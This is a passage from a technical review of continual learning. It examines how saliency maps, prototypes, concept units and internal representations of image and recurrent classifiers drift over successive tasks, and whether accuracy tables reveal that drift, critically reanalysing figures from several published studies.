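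RRR penalizes a correction as strongly as a further error. Suppose a stored map has 60% of its weight on foliage and 40% on the bird. If later training reduces the foliage to 30%, the two shares differ from the stored ones by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Raising the foliage to 90% incurs the same penalty. For a single picture, this preserves the mistake without making it worse. The mistake could spread if the shared layers keep responding to foliage and also produce the maps for later classes, but this example doesn't show that.

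Maps taken in the middle of a sequence may be especially likely to contain such mistakes. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) argues that a network trained on all tasks jointly can often ignore a misleading cue easily, while one trained on the same tasks in sequence has far more trouble avoiding it. A network that has seen only the first task can't yet have learned from later tasks that the cue fails. Leaving out the maps would not remove the problem entirely, since *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* reports that biased data can induce shortcuts through the retained memory as well as through the incoming data.

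Elisha and colleagues replace the stored targets with masks made without the learner. Their method, C3L, works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "curved beak".
2. An optional filter removes attributes that are rare or hard to locate.
3. SAM 3, a model that finds regions matching a text prompt, marks the attributes in each replay picture. The marked regions together form the concept mask.
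4. During training, one penalty pushes the network's relevance map to be high inside the mask. Another keeps the pattern of relevance outside the mask similar to a stored pattern.

They expect the first penalty to reduce the background's influence too. LRP relevance adds up to roughly the class score, so a larger share inside the mask leaves a smaller share outside. They call this "crowding out" but treat it as a hypothesis to check, because the sum is only approximate and relevance can be negative.

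C3L still relies partly on stored maps, because the background pattern in the last step comes from the learner. The penalty on this pattern ignores overall strength, so the background can fade but keeps its relative pattern. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that C3L weakens background cues present when the maps were stored but does not fully remove them.

### C3L's results, and where the gains come from

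On all five image datasets, C3L had the highest accuracy and least forgetting of the continual learners compared, with both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B. The table gives final accuracy, with forgetting (the average drop from each old task's best score) in brackets. Every method except joint training stored 1,000 images for replay.

| Method | Birds, ResNet-18 | Birds, ViT-B | ImageNet-R, ViT-B |
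|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 64.34% (14.25) | 70.92% (8.48) | 72.27% (9.13) |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 72.21% (9.10) | 76.94% (4.82) | 78.83% (4.12) |
| RRR with LRP | 73.25% (8.42) | 78.09% (4.17) | 79.48% (3.35) |
| C3L | 79.73% (5.32) | 83.65% (2.92) | 82.74% (1.89) |
| Joint training | 83.04% | 86.12% | 84.59% |

ImageNet-R consists of drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. The RRR rows show that changing the explanation method makes a difference of only about a point, so most of C3L's lead comes from something else.

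That source may not be the removal of a loop, because the masks also give the network information that ordinary labels lack. A version of C3L that applied the masks to every training picture reached 87.21% on the birds with ViT-B, above joint training without masks. Another version, which stored no pictures, reached 80.94%, ten points above replay. Elisha and colleagues swapped the machine-made masks for human part labels on another dataset, and C3L still outscored RRR, 58.83% to 51.34%. This rules out the particular language and segmentation models as the cause, but the human labels are extra information too.

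The best test of the loop is a version that kept the concept masks but used the learner's own stored maps as targets inside and outside the masks. It scored 80.13% on the birds and 80.32% on ImageNet-R, 3.5 and 2.4 points below the full method. This is consistent with stored targets lowering accuracy, but the version also measured background changes differently, which may explain part of the gap. A more direct test would store a map known to be wrong and track the error through later tasks.

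Elisha and colleagues also tested localisation and resistance to misleading cues. With ResNet-18, they compared C3L with RRR and with two methods designed to reduce bias, BGS and BiasPruner:

| Test | RRR | BGS | BiasPruner | C3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of map and bird (mean IoU) | 52.59 | 49.65 | 50.24 | 58.77 |
| Accuracy on skin conditions, where skin tone misleads | 38.69% | 56.85% | 58.13% | 60.47% |
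| Accuracy on ImageNet classes, where added noise misleads | 31.49% | 51.39% | 48.52% | 64.19% |

They concede that C3L localises better partly because its training rewards relevance on parts of the object. BGS and BiasPruner had worse maps than RRR on the birds but beat it by 17 to 20 points on the tests with misleading cues. The datasets differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, good localisation might not help, because a map shows only where the evidence is, and a network can use the wrong property of the right region. For example, skin tone covers the same pixels as the skin condition, and added noise covers the object as well as the background.

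They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on 2,500 ImageNet pictures and tested them on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. C3L raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 8.59% to 20.15% and ViT-B's on ObjectNet from 33.92% to 58.04%. With RRR, the accuracies were 7.92% and 34.49%. C3L's gains in robustness are large, but they come from a single round of fine-tuning, so they do not show how an old skill fares over a sequence of tasks.

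### Does evidence move while accuracy holds?

In the 2020 study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, accuracy over all classes fell steeply. For the one picture that the paper follows through the sequence, the replay network's answer became wrong as its saliency map drifted. With RRR, the map stayed close to the original and the answer was right except at one stage, when the map had also moved. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that keeping the original saliency is important for keeping the original accuracy. Elisha and colleagues credit the study with showing that networks often preserve accuracy while their attention shifts to spurious features, but its results do not show this.

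The last column of the first table is the closest their data come to showing a silent change. Under plain replay, the map missed the bird in 20% of correct answers just after learning and in 31% at the end. The set of correct answers also changed in between, so some of this rise may come from forgetting pictures whose maps had hit the bird. Tracking only the pictures classified correctly at both times, as the chest X-ray study did, would rule out this explanation.

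Their pointing-game figures also allow a rough estimate of accuracy in the same evaluation:

share correct = hit rate × share of hits answered correctly / share of correct answers that hit

The share of hits answered correctly was 64.1% when each task was learned and 65.1% at the end. The reported change in hit rate implies a rate of about 69.8% when each task was learned. These figures give an accuracy of about 56% at that point and 51% at the end. The hit rate therefore fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell by 5.

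That would be a fairly good example of evidence moving more than accuracy, but the reported final accuracy was 19.8%. The mismatch is larger for TOPIC. Its maps hit the bird 72.7% of the time, and the network answered correctly in 97.4% of those hits, which implies an accuracy of at least 70%, but the reported figure is 26.2%. Averaging tasks of different sizes cannot explain a gap this large. Perhaps the network only had to choose among the classes in each task during the pointing game, which is much easier. Until that is clear, the estimate is too uncertain to show that accuracy held.

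TOPIC shows the opposite pattern, since its hit rate on old tasks barely changed while its accuracy over all classes collapsed. This is unsurprising for birds, because a network's saliency can fall on a sparrow even when the network predicts the wrong species.

The C3L paper reports a stronger case, although the evidence moves towards the object. Elisha and colleagues tracked test pictures from the first bird task through all ten tasks with ViT-B. The share of the class score attributed to concept regions rose from 0.52 after the first task to 0.72 after the tenth, while the background's share fell from 0.46 to 0.28. Average forgetting in this setting was 2.92 points. A record from the first checkpoint that nearly half the evidence came from the background would be badly out of date by the end, and the accuracy table would barely show the change.

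Accuracy held only approximately. The forgetting figure averages nine old tasks, so the first task may have lost more or less than three points, and with just under 600 test pictures per task in the standard split, a three-point loss is about two standard errors. C3L also trains the network to shift relevance in this direction, so the result doesn't show that evidence drifts without such training.

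Elisha and colleagues set out to prevent visual evidence from drifting towards the background in networks without C3L, but they support the existence of this drift with example pictures and scores taken at the end of training. For RRR and two other methods that use saliency in training, only their tests on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet measure both accuracy and the overlap between map and object before and after an update. The evidence hardly moved in these tests, with overlap changing by at most 1.3 points and accuracy by at most 2.3. Larger shifts may occur elsewhere, because these methods try to keep maps stable and had only one round of fine-tuning.

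Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) gave a clearer demonstration, without saliency maps, in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*. They converted some CIFAR-100 pictures to greyscale. In an unbiased task, half the pictures in every class are greyscale. In the most biased task, 99% of the pictures in some classes are greyscale, and 99% in the other classes are in colour. To measure a network's reliance on colour, they changed only the colour of pictures it had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

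After ten tasks, a network's predictions on the unbiased first task depended more on colour if the tenth task had been biased than if it had not. First-task accuracy was roughly the same in both cases. Because this compares networks with different training histories rather than one network at two times, both may have lost accuracy on the first task. Still, nobody could have told from the accuracy table which network had come to rely more on colour. The effect was strongest when the learning method favoured new tasks over old ones. The comparison excluded PackNet because it freezes old weights.

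*A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2023) reports that audio classifiers can also stay accurate while their explanations change. SHAP assigns credit to inputs by hiding different combinations of them and watching the output. On spoken commands, recurrent networks trained with replay reached 80% to 90% accuracy, compared with 20% without it, but their explanations were further from those of a jointly trained network. Networks whose recurrent part was random and fixed had comparable accuracy, and their explanations stayed close to those of the jointly trained network.

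This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Cossu and colleagues compare the continual learner with a different network, not with its own earlier state. The measure they used for the recurrent networks is also the squared difference between two totals:

M = (1/K) (Σ S_i − Σ J_i)²

S and J are the positive SHAP values of the two networks over K inputs. Two explanations that highlight entirely different moments of a recording get a perfect score if their totals match. A large M may mean only that one network gives higher class scores than the other.

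### Noisy maps and the choice of method

Even a before-and-after comparison depends on how reliable the maps are. In the pointing game, if two spots on a map have almost equal values, a tiny change in the weights can turn a hit into a miss. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid can instead hide a real shift in evidence, because each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and a beak and the leaf behind it may fall in the same cell.

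Ebrahimi and colleagues dealt with this partly by trying several methods. On the birds, RRR finished at 23.6% accuracy with Grad-CAM and 21.5% with either of the others, compared with 19.8% for plain replay. They also note that Grad-CAM and plain gradients pass published "sanity checks", which test whether a map responds to changes in the network's weights and data. They report that SmoothGrad does not. This matters for inspection records because a method insensitive to the weights could produce the same map after an update that changed the skill completely.

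Elisha and colleagues ran C3L on ImageNet-R with four explanation methods and found final accuracies between 80.92% and 82.74%. They scored every method's localisation with Grad-CAM, although C3L trains on LRP maps, which is a sensible precaution against rewarding C3L for fitting one kind of map.

These checks mostly show that training with maps works whichever method makes them, but they don't show that different methods would agree about how far an old skill's evidence moved. In the chest X-ray study, the choice of method reversed which network seemed more stable. Repeating the ten-task measurement of relevance shares with a second method would take little effort and would show whether the rise from 0.52 to 0.72 depends on LRP. Blurring the background at each checkpoint would be better still, since it tests whether the network's answer depends on the background.

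### When a record becomes a training target

A saliency map can be a useful record even if the skill it describes is bad. If a map made in March accurately shows that a bird classifier relied on foliage, someone can compare it with a map made in June. But training the classifier to match the March map preserves its reliance on foliage along with everything else the map records. Before using a stored map as a training target, someone therefore needs to check whether the network was right to use that evidence, as well as whether the map describes the network correctly.

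Training on a map also makes it less useful for detecting change. RRR penalises every departure from the stored maps, so close agreement on those pictures shows that the penalty worked, but it is poor evidence of how the network treats other pictures of the same class. In the bird experiment, the hit rate on old test pictures fell by 15.6 points despite the penalty on stored ones. The pictures and maps in an inspection record should therefore stay out of the replay memory.

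## Image classifiers that explain themselves by named parts and concepts

Some image classifiers compute an explanation as part of classifying an image, so they don't need a separate method to make a saliency map. Prototypical-part models compare regions of a picture with stored example patches and add up the similarities. Concept-based models first score named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then work out the class from those scores. Both kinds have a numbered list of components, so an inspector can record what each one does and check each one again after an update.

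### How a prototype finds its match

Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, adapted a prototypical-part network called ProtoPNet to learn new classes over time. The backbone turns a picture into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each class has ten prototypes, which are vectors that stand for patches of training pictures. If a prototype is at distance d from a cell of the grid, their similarity is

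similarity = log( (d + 1) / (d + η) )

where η is a tiny constant. The network takes each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the grid, and a class's score is the sum over its own prototypes. The explanation highlights the best-matching region and shows it beside the patch that the prototype stands for.

For new classes, ICICLE adds new prototypes and keeps training the backbone, which changes the feature vectors that the old prototypes meet. Suppose a picture shows a cardinal on a leafy branch, and prototype 3 of the cardinal class stands for the red crest. With η at 0.0001, two checkpoints might look like this:

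| | Crest: distance, similarity | Leaf: distance, similarity | Prototype 3's best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.1, 2.40 | 1.0, 0.69 | Crest, 2.40 |
| After the update | 0.5, 1.10 | 0.1, 2.40 | Leaf, 2.40 |

If the other nine prototypes contribute what they did before, the class score and predicted label don't change. The log entry "cardinal, prototype 3, similarity 2.40" is also the same on both dates. But a record that prototype 3 matches the crest is now false for this picture.

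Rymarczyk and colleagues call such changes interpretability concept drift. They define it as the average absolute change in similarity across the grid between the old and new models on the same picture. In the example, it is (1.30 + 1.70) / 49, or about 0.06. A drop of 0.1 in every cell would give a higher score, 0.10, even though the best match wouldn't move. Similarities to old prototypes did drop in their experiments as the network learned new tasks, so this measure alone doesn't show whether a region moved or only became fainter. For their main results, they instead used IoU to measure how much the highlighted regions overlapped.

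To hold the prototypes in place, they keep a copy of the network from before the new task. For each old prototype and each new picture, they find where the old network matched best and penalise any change in similarity there:

penalty = Σ over selected cells |old similarity − new similarity|

They select only one cell in 49, which gave the best accuracy and lets the backbone change elsewhere. In the cardinal example, the crest's fall from 2.40 to 1.10 would be penalized. But if the crest stayed at 2.40 and the leaf rose to 2.60, the match would move to the leaf without a penalty. ICICLE stores no old pictures, so it applies the penalty only to pictures of new classes, which protects the match on cardinals indirectly at best.

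### Overlap and accuracy on the birds

The main experiment divided 200 bird species into four tasks of 50. The table shows the average overlap between the regions highlighted for each old task when it was learned and those highlighted at later checkpoints. The accuracies are from the end of training, when the network was given the task each picture belonged to.

| Method | Overlap (IoU), tasks 1 / 2 / 3 | Final accuracy, tasks 1 / 2 / 3 |
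|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 0.115 / 0.149 / 0.260 | 0.7% / 1.6% / 3.2% |
| EWC | 0.192 / 0.481 / 0.467 | 24.4% / 37.8% / 53.9% |
| ICICLE | 0.705 / 0.753 / 0.742 | 52.3% / 66.3% / 70.9% |

Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.74 share about 85% of their area. But the average IoU would be nearly the same, 0.75, if three-quarters of the prototypes kept exactly the same region and the rest moved to regions that didn't overlap their old ones.

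Under plain further training, the explanations and the accuracy both collapsed. ICICLE's first task also lost both, with accuracy falling from 80.6% to 51.4% in the one run with published scores for every stage. The second and third tasks come closer to explanations changing while accuracy holds. The image regions used in their explanations shifted somewhat, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7% and from 75.9% to 72.5%. With about 1,450 test pictures per task, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so even these losses are probably more than noise.

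EWC's third task might be a better case, but its accuracy when first learned is not in the paper. EWC scored 60.2% on the fourth task just after learning it. If accuracy on the third task started at a similar level, it fell by about six points while roughly a third of the highlighted area moved.

Accuracy can also change while the highlighted regions stay the same. When the network had to choose among all 200 species, its accuracy on the first task was 2.8%, because newer classes tended to get higher scores. Adding a constant to the scores of each old task raised it to 23.3% without changing the prototypes or the backbone, so the regions did not change.

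The regulariser accounts for most of ICICLE's gain in accuracy. Without ICICLE's additions, average accuracy was 21.6% when the task was known. The regulariser raised it to 55.9%, and starting new prototypes close to old ones raised it further to 65.4%. The overlap figures are for whole methods, so they don't isolate the regulariser's effect on the regions. Freezing the backbone and the old prototypes would keep every region in place, but average accuracy with both frozen was 56.0%.

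### Concepts that several classes share

A concept bottleneck model has one unit for each named concept, and its final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units. In *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when new classes reuse some old concepts and add others. A model that identifies cats by their whiskers, pointy ears and four legs can reuse "four legs" for golden retrievers and add "floppy ears". Training on retrievers can then change the "four legs" unit that the cat class also uses.

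Agrawal and colleagues propose three measures:

- **Concept linear accuracy** is how well a newly trained linear classifier can predict the class from the concept units.
- **Concept-class relationship forgetting** is how far that accuracy falls, for classes learned at an earlier stage, when the units come from a later checkpoint.
- **Active concept ratio** compares how often the concepts introduced at one stage switch on for pictures from another.

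In bottleneck models trained in five stages with replay, relationship forgetting was 14.5 percentage points on 100 ImageNet classes, 9.3 on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on birds. The models lost much more on classes than on concepts. Class accuracy fell by 59, 74 and 36 points, though this was measured with a smaller replay memory. Two other methods against forgetting, A-GEM and DER++, did no better on ImageNet, where accuracy on old classes fell by 68 and 64 points.

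Relationship forgetting measures whether the concept units still carry enough information to separate the classes. Despite its name, it doesn't test the weights the model had learned between concepts and classes, because a new linear classifier is trained at each checkpoint. If an update swapped the "whiskers" unit with the "floppy ears" unit, the new classifier would swap their weights, and the measured forgetting would be zero even though both names would be wrong. CKA had the same limitation for Share's basis vectors.

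The paper's own model, MuCIL, kept much more of both. With a replay memory of 2,000 pictures, its accuracy on old ImageNet classes fell by 9 points, and relationship forgetting was 1.7 points. But a comparison of two ways to train MuCIL shows how much performance on classes and concepts can differ. One version replayed each old picture with its class and concept labels, and the other replayed it with only its class.

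| | Class accuracy, with / without concept labels | Accuracy from concept units, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2% / 67.2% | 76.5% / 45.1% |
| Birds | 81.4% / 78.4% | 79.1% / 13.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 79.7% / 79.0% | 77.2% / 59.0% |

On the birds, leaving out the concept labels lowered class accuracy by three points and made the concept units nearly useless for telling species apart. MuCIL's design makes this possible. It computes a vector c_j for each concept j from the picture and the concept's text, and scores a class by

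score = Σ_j c_j · y

where y is a text embedding of the class name. The concept units read the same vectors through a separate layer, and the class score doesn't pass through that layer. An inspector who reads the units is therefore reading a side output. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the class score has to pass through the units, so damage to them is more likely to reach the answers.

The table compares two models only at the end of training, so it can't establish that either model's concepts changed while its accuracy on old classes held. It does show that models with class scores near 80% can have concept units that differ greatly in quality.

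### Units that no longer match their names

Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, tested the names directly. In one set of experiments, they trained a backbone on the first group of classes and then froze it. On top are two linear layers:

class scores = W_F W_C f(x) + b

Here f(x) stands for the frozen features, W_C turns them into concept scores, and W_F turns the concept scores into class scores. When new classes arrive, a language model lists concepts for them. Training adjusts each unit in W_C, old or new, to follow the scores a vision-language model gives that unit's concept on the new pictures. A regulariser can keep the old units' outputs on those pictures close to their values before this training. Finally, the learner refits W_F for all classes, using real features for the new classes and simulated features for the old ones.

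To test a unit, Javadi and colleagues recorded its activity over all the test pictures. They compared this pattern with the scores that CLIP, another vision-language model, gave each of 979 concepts on the same pictures. A unit passed if its own name was among the five closest matches. Random names would pass about 0.5% of the time. These are the results on a subset of ImageNet:

| Later phases | Class accuracy, with / without regulariser | Units that match their names, with / without |
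|---|---|---|
| 5, with 10 new classes each | 67.8% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 54.3% |
| 10, with 5 new classes each | 66.2% / 64.9% | 74.9% / 41.6% |
| 20, with 3 new classes each | 66.9% / 66.1% | 57.7% / 23.6% |

After 20 phases without the regulariser, fewer than one unit in four matched its name. Class accuracy was only 0.8 points lower than with the regulariser, probably because refitting the final layer lets W_F use each unit for whatever it now responds to. Units may also change meaning more easily when each phase adds few classes. In pictures of only three new classes, the scores for "fins" and "water" might rise and fall together, so a unit named "fins" could fit the training target by following either.

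This is the best evidence in these studies that class accuracy does not reflect changes in what components mean, but it also compares two models rather than two checkpoints of one model. The accuracy is averaged over all phases and includes both new and old classes. Old classes lost an average of 16.9 points over time in the 20-phase setting, even with the regulariser. Some units may also have failed to match their names from the start, and a version with frozen concept units would show how many.

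Some of the mismatch could come from describing the same classifier differently. With f frozen, the product W_F W_C plays the same role as ELLA's L s_t, so W_C and W_F can change together without altering any class score. Comparing an old class's row of the product before and after a phase would help to separate such changes from changes in how the class is scored. The rows can be compared directly because they have the same length at every phase, however many concepts the learner has added.

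Freezing the old concept units would avoid the problem and may not reduce accuracy much. IN2, an earlier model that freezes them, reached only 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 20 phases, compared with 67.8% for CI-CBM. But CI-CBM fell to 16.9% without its simulated examples of old classes, so IN2's low score may have little to do with its frozen concepts.

Javadi and colleagues also tried storing the average concept scores of each old class and using them to simulate the old classes in later phases. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 27.2% with these averages, against 67.8% when they stored averages of the frozen backbone's features instead. They attribute the failure to changes in the concept layer, which had gained units and shifted the old ones since they computed the averages. The out-of-date averages visibly lowered accuracy because the learner depended on them, whereas an inspector's notes about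 the same units would have gone out of date without affecting accuracy.

### A fixed name on a moving component

Built-in explanations make a change easier to look for, but someone still has to check. Changes are easier to see in prototype networks than in concept models because prototype networks highlight a region of every picture. Someone who compares the highlighted pictures from two dates can see the match move from the crest to the leaf. A concept model gives only a name and a number, so it can still output "curved beak, 0.9" after the unit has started responding to something else. The label for line thickness in Mendez and Eaton's network was at least based on experiments on the component, whereas developers of most concept models choose the label first and then try to train the unit to match it.

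Sometimes a unit matches its named concept poorly from the start. When Javadi and colleagues hid half of the concepts from a bird classifier, its explanation of the tree swallow replaced "blue head" with "blue eyes". They count this as a related visual cue, but tree swallows have dark eyes, so the unit was probably responding to blue feathers. Agrawal and colleagues found slightly more relationship forgetting on ImageNet when a model received every concept name at the start (16.3 points, compared with 14.5). They suggest that units for concepts not yet taught picked up spurious meanings that later changed.

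Training can also tie a unit to a concept's name without ensuring that the unit detects the concept. MuCIL has a loss that makes each concept's text embedding recoverable from its vector c_j, and the match reached a cosine similarity of 0.998. But the loss applies to every known concept on every picture, whether or not the concept is present, so the vector for "whiskers" can satisfy it on a picture of a truck by encoding the word. The concept labels don't ensure detection either, because MuCIL's training gives every picture of a class the same labels. A retriever with its head out of the frame is still labelled as having floppy ears, so a unit that recognises retrievers by their fur can score as well as one that detects ears.

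In a bottleneck model, someone can correct a concept score by hand and see whether the predicted class changes. Agrawal and colleagues turned some wrong answers into right ones this way, using a linear classifier trained on MuCIL's units. Such corrections test how the classifier uses a concept score, but not how the network computes that score from the picture. To test that, someone has to edit the picture, for example by covering the beak, and repeat the edit at each checkpoint.

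*Tree of Concepts* (2026), a method for clinical data, defines its concepts once with a shallow decision tree and keeps those definitions fixed while the network that predicts the concepts from patient data continues to train. The paper claims that this keeps the meaning of the explanations from drifting, but fixed definitions guarantee only what the concepts are supposed to mean. The retrained network could still come to predict a concept from a different, correlated measurement. The tree makes this easy to check, because anyone can apply its rules to a patient's data and compare the result with the network's prediction. The same comparison can be run on invented patients whose measurements are not correlated.

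## Following an old task's internal code through later training

Most of the concept studies compared finished models, so they could not show how one skill changed over time. Two studies from 2026 each saved a checkpoint of one network after every task and examined the internals of each checkpoint. Si and Qin measured how far whole patterns of activity moved. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues tracked individual features in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*.

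### Representational drift

Si and Qin took their central idea from neuroscience. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed the same neurons in mice for a month. The mice already navigated a virtual T-shaped maze almost perfectly, but over several weeks individual neurons changed where in the maze they were most active. A decoder (a classifier that predicts task information from neural activity) performed worse as the number of days between its training and test data increased. The population as a whole still carried stable information for more than a week.

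Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues add that the changes must accumulate, which excludes activity that only fluctuates around a fixed pattern. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes one proposal, that behaviour survives because the activity drifts in a "null coding space", the directions that downstream neurons do not use. These directions are analogous to ELLA's null directions.

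Drift is hard to measure in animals because an experimenter can't give them exactly the same input twice. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, some of the measured drift comes from changes in how the animal samples what is in front of it. An artificial network doesn't have this problem because it can receive exactly the same input at every checkpoint.

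### The first task at every later checkpoint

Si and Qin trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, in 20 tasks of five classes each. They also trained a recurrent network with 256 units on 18 short cognitive tasks. In a typical cognitive task, the network waits while a fixation signal is on, receives a direction as its stimulus, and responds with a direction when the signal goes off. After each task, Si and Qin showed each network the same held-out examples from task 1 and saved its activations. They trained ten networks for every condition.

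Si and Qin also removed one source of false drift from the image network. Batch normalisation, a standard part of a ResNet, keeps running averages of the training data, and these averages shift as the data change. They replaced batch normalisation with a version that normalises each picture separately.

With replay, the recurrent network kept nearly all of its skills. When it was retested on each task at every later checkpoint, its accuracy was almost always at least 0.95. The few exceptions included tests of "Go" tasks, where the response points towards the stimulus, just after the network had learned "Anti" tasks, where it points away. Although accuracy stayed high, the network's activity on the first task kept changing. The table shows the correlation between its activity on that task at the first checkpoint and at the last, 17 tasks later.

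| What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity over a trial | about 0.63 |
| The activity of all units over the full trial | 0.59 |
| Each unit's time course within a trial (its tuning) | about 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54° between two patterns. The correlation for full trials fell steadily as more tasks came between the checkpoints. Random noise in the units can't explain this decline, because noise would lower the correlation about equally however far apart the checkpoints were. Longer training might explain it, because each new task adds up to 5,000 training steps. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of learning new tasks. A control network that kept practising task 1 for the same number of steps would help to separate them. It isn't obvious that learning new tasks increases the drift, since van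 der Veldt and colleagues cite an experiment in which new environments slowed it in mice.

These numbers are evidence of silent change in single units. For example, a note that one unit is active mainly during the stimulus could easily be false 17 tasks later, even though the network still does the task well. The 0.95 threshold allows accuracy to fall by a few points, so some scores may have fallen by more than noise, but none of this resembles catastrophic forgetting.

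In the image network, replay also kept accuracy on old tasks high while the activations for task-1 pictures drifted, faster in later layers than in earlier ones. The similarities between pictures' activations were more stable than the activations themselves. For each checkpoint, Si and Qin calculated how similar the network's responses were for every pair of pictures, then compared these tables of similarities using CKA, the measure that Kaushik and colleagues applied to Share's basis. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was between 0.87 and 0.97 for neighbouring checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 more tasks. In the first stage, it was about 0.64 even for neighbouring checkpoints. Because CKA ignores rotations, Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift is consistent with changes that roughly preserve the similarities between pictures.

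At the strong setting Si and Qin used, EWC nearly froze the activations, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting, which trains a network to keep its old outputs on the new pictures, allowed an intermediate amount of drift. Si and Qin warn against ranking the methods by these results, since they didn't match the methods for accuracy on old or new tasks. They also used a single task order and always told the network which task a picture came from.

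### Movement that has no effect on the answer

A classifier uses only a few of the directions in which its input can vary. The last stage of a ResNet-18 passes 512 features to the classifier, but the scores for five classes depend on at most five directions in that feature space. If the classifier stays fixed, the features can change along at least 507 other directions without changing any score.

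Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, used this to split any change in activity, Δh, into two parts:

Δh = Δh CCᵀ + Δh NNᵀ

The columns of C span the directions that the old task's classifier uses, and the columns of N span the rest. Only movement in the directions the classifier uses can change the old task's scores. Anthes and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, froze each classifier once the network had learned its task, and measured movement in both sets of directions for the first task's pictures. Among methods with roughly equal accuracy on the first task, those with more movement in the unused directions tended to learn the last task better. EWC and a similar method restricted movement in the unused directions as well as the used ones, which Anthes and colleagues argue lowers the network's ability to learn without protecting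 the old answers any better.

People who inspect networks have more reason to worry about the unused directions. Suppose someone has fitted a probe to detect grass in a network that tells five bird species apart. If the species classifier doesn't use grass, the probe may read activity along a direction that the old task does not constrain. Later training can then change that activity and make the probe fail while every species score stays the same.

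Si and Qin's replay networks could change in more ways than this, because replay can also adjust the old classifier. If all activity rotates by 90° and the classifier's weights rotate with it, the similarity between the old and new activity drops to zero, even though the skill is the same and only its encoding has changed.

### Drift and reliance can change separately

A skill can also change without any measured drift in its internal code. In the two-feature ELLA example, we can treat the output as the activity of one hidden unit. Switching from one cue to the other leaves that activity exactly the same on every old input, so any comparison based on those inputs finds no drift. Measuring drift on ordinary examples from the old task can therefore miss the same changes that replay misses.

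A high CKA doesn't rule out a change in the features a network relies on, either. Suppose one checkpoint groups pictures by animal and another groups them by background, and each animal in the test pictures always appears against its own background. If each checkpoint gives every picture in a class the same activation and keeps the classes equally far apart, both produce the same table of similarities and CKA is 1. Some of the stability Si and Qin found may show only that the network still separated the five classes. Comparing the ten independently trained networks with one another would give a useful baseline, because two networks that share only the task would also score above zero.

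The design of the recurrent tasks implies one change in what the network relies on, although Si and Qin don't discuss it. Besides the stimulus, the network receives a separate rule signal for each of the 18 tasks. A network that can do both a Go task and its Anti counterpart has to use the rule signal, because the same stimulus calls for opposite responses in the two tasks. By the last checkpoint, switching the signal from Go to Anti should therefore reverse the response. A network that has learned only the first task has had no chance to learn this, because it has never received another rule signal. Tests on the first task can't reveal the difference because the rule signal is the same on every trial, just as "girls' school" is the same for every pupil in one of ELLA's schools. This change is harmless and necessary for learning both tasks, but it would make an early record of how the skill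 responds to the rule signal out of date.

The image network does not support a similar conclusion, because the change in its internal code does not show whether it began to use different parts of the pictures. Editing the pictures at each checkpoint would show this.

### The cost of holding the old code still

To find out whether drift helps a network to keep learning, Si and Qin tried to stop it. After the first task, they stored the activations of the last two stages for a fixed set of task-1 pictures, then added a penalty to replay:

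loss = replay loss + λ × average of (squared movement of the activations / squared length of the old activations)

As the penalty weight λ increased, the final drift shrank and accuracy on task 1 held, but accuracy on newly introduced tasks fell. Replay alone already preserved the old task, so the penalty reduced new learning without making the old skill noticeably more accurate.

Si and Qin caution that the penalty changes the whole training problem, so it may hinder learning for reasons unrelated to drift itself, and a different form of anchoring might hinder it less. One possibility that follows from the work of Anthes and colleagues is to anchor only the directions that the old classifier uses. That would keep the scores stable for the stored pictures but leave saved probes and unit labels unprotected.

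The penalty's effect on accuracy may also depend on how much it constrains. For an image of the usual size, it applies to all of the roughly 75,000 activations in the last two stages of a ResNet-18. RRR, the method that stores saliency maps, constrains only the 49 cells of a Grad-CAM map, and it improved accuracy on bird species. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

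Even perfect anchoring would not guarantee that old records stay accurate, because it applies only to the stored pictures. The skill in the two-feature example could switch cues without penalty.

### Features that overlap and fade

Masip and colleagues start from the idea that a layer encodes each feature, such as "yellow" or "curved edge", as a direction in its activations. The activation for an input x is then a weighted sum:

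a(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) φ_i

Here f_i(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the input, and the feature vector φ_i gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes it. Layers usually encode more features than they have dimensions, so the vectors overlap and compete for space. The allocated capacity of a feature measures how much of a direction it has to itself:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

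A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 at an angle of 60° have a capacity of 0.8 each. If the first then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. So a feature can lose capacity by turning towards another one (overlap) or by becoming weaker than its neighbours (fading).

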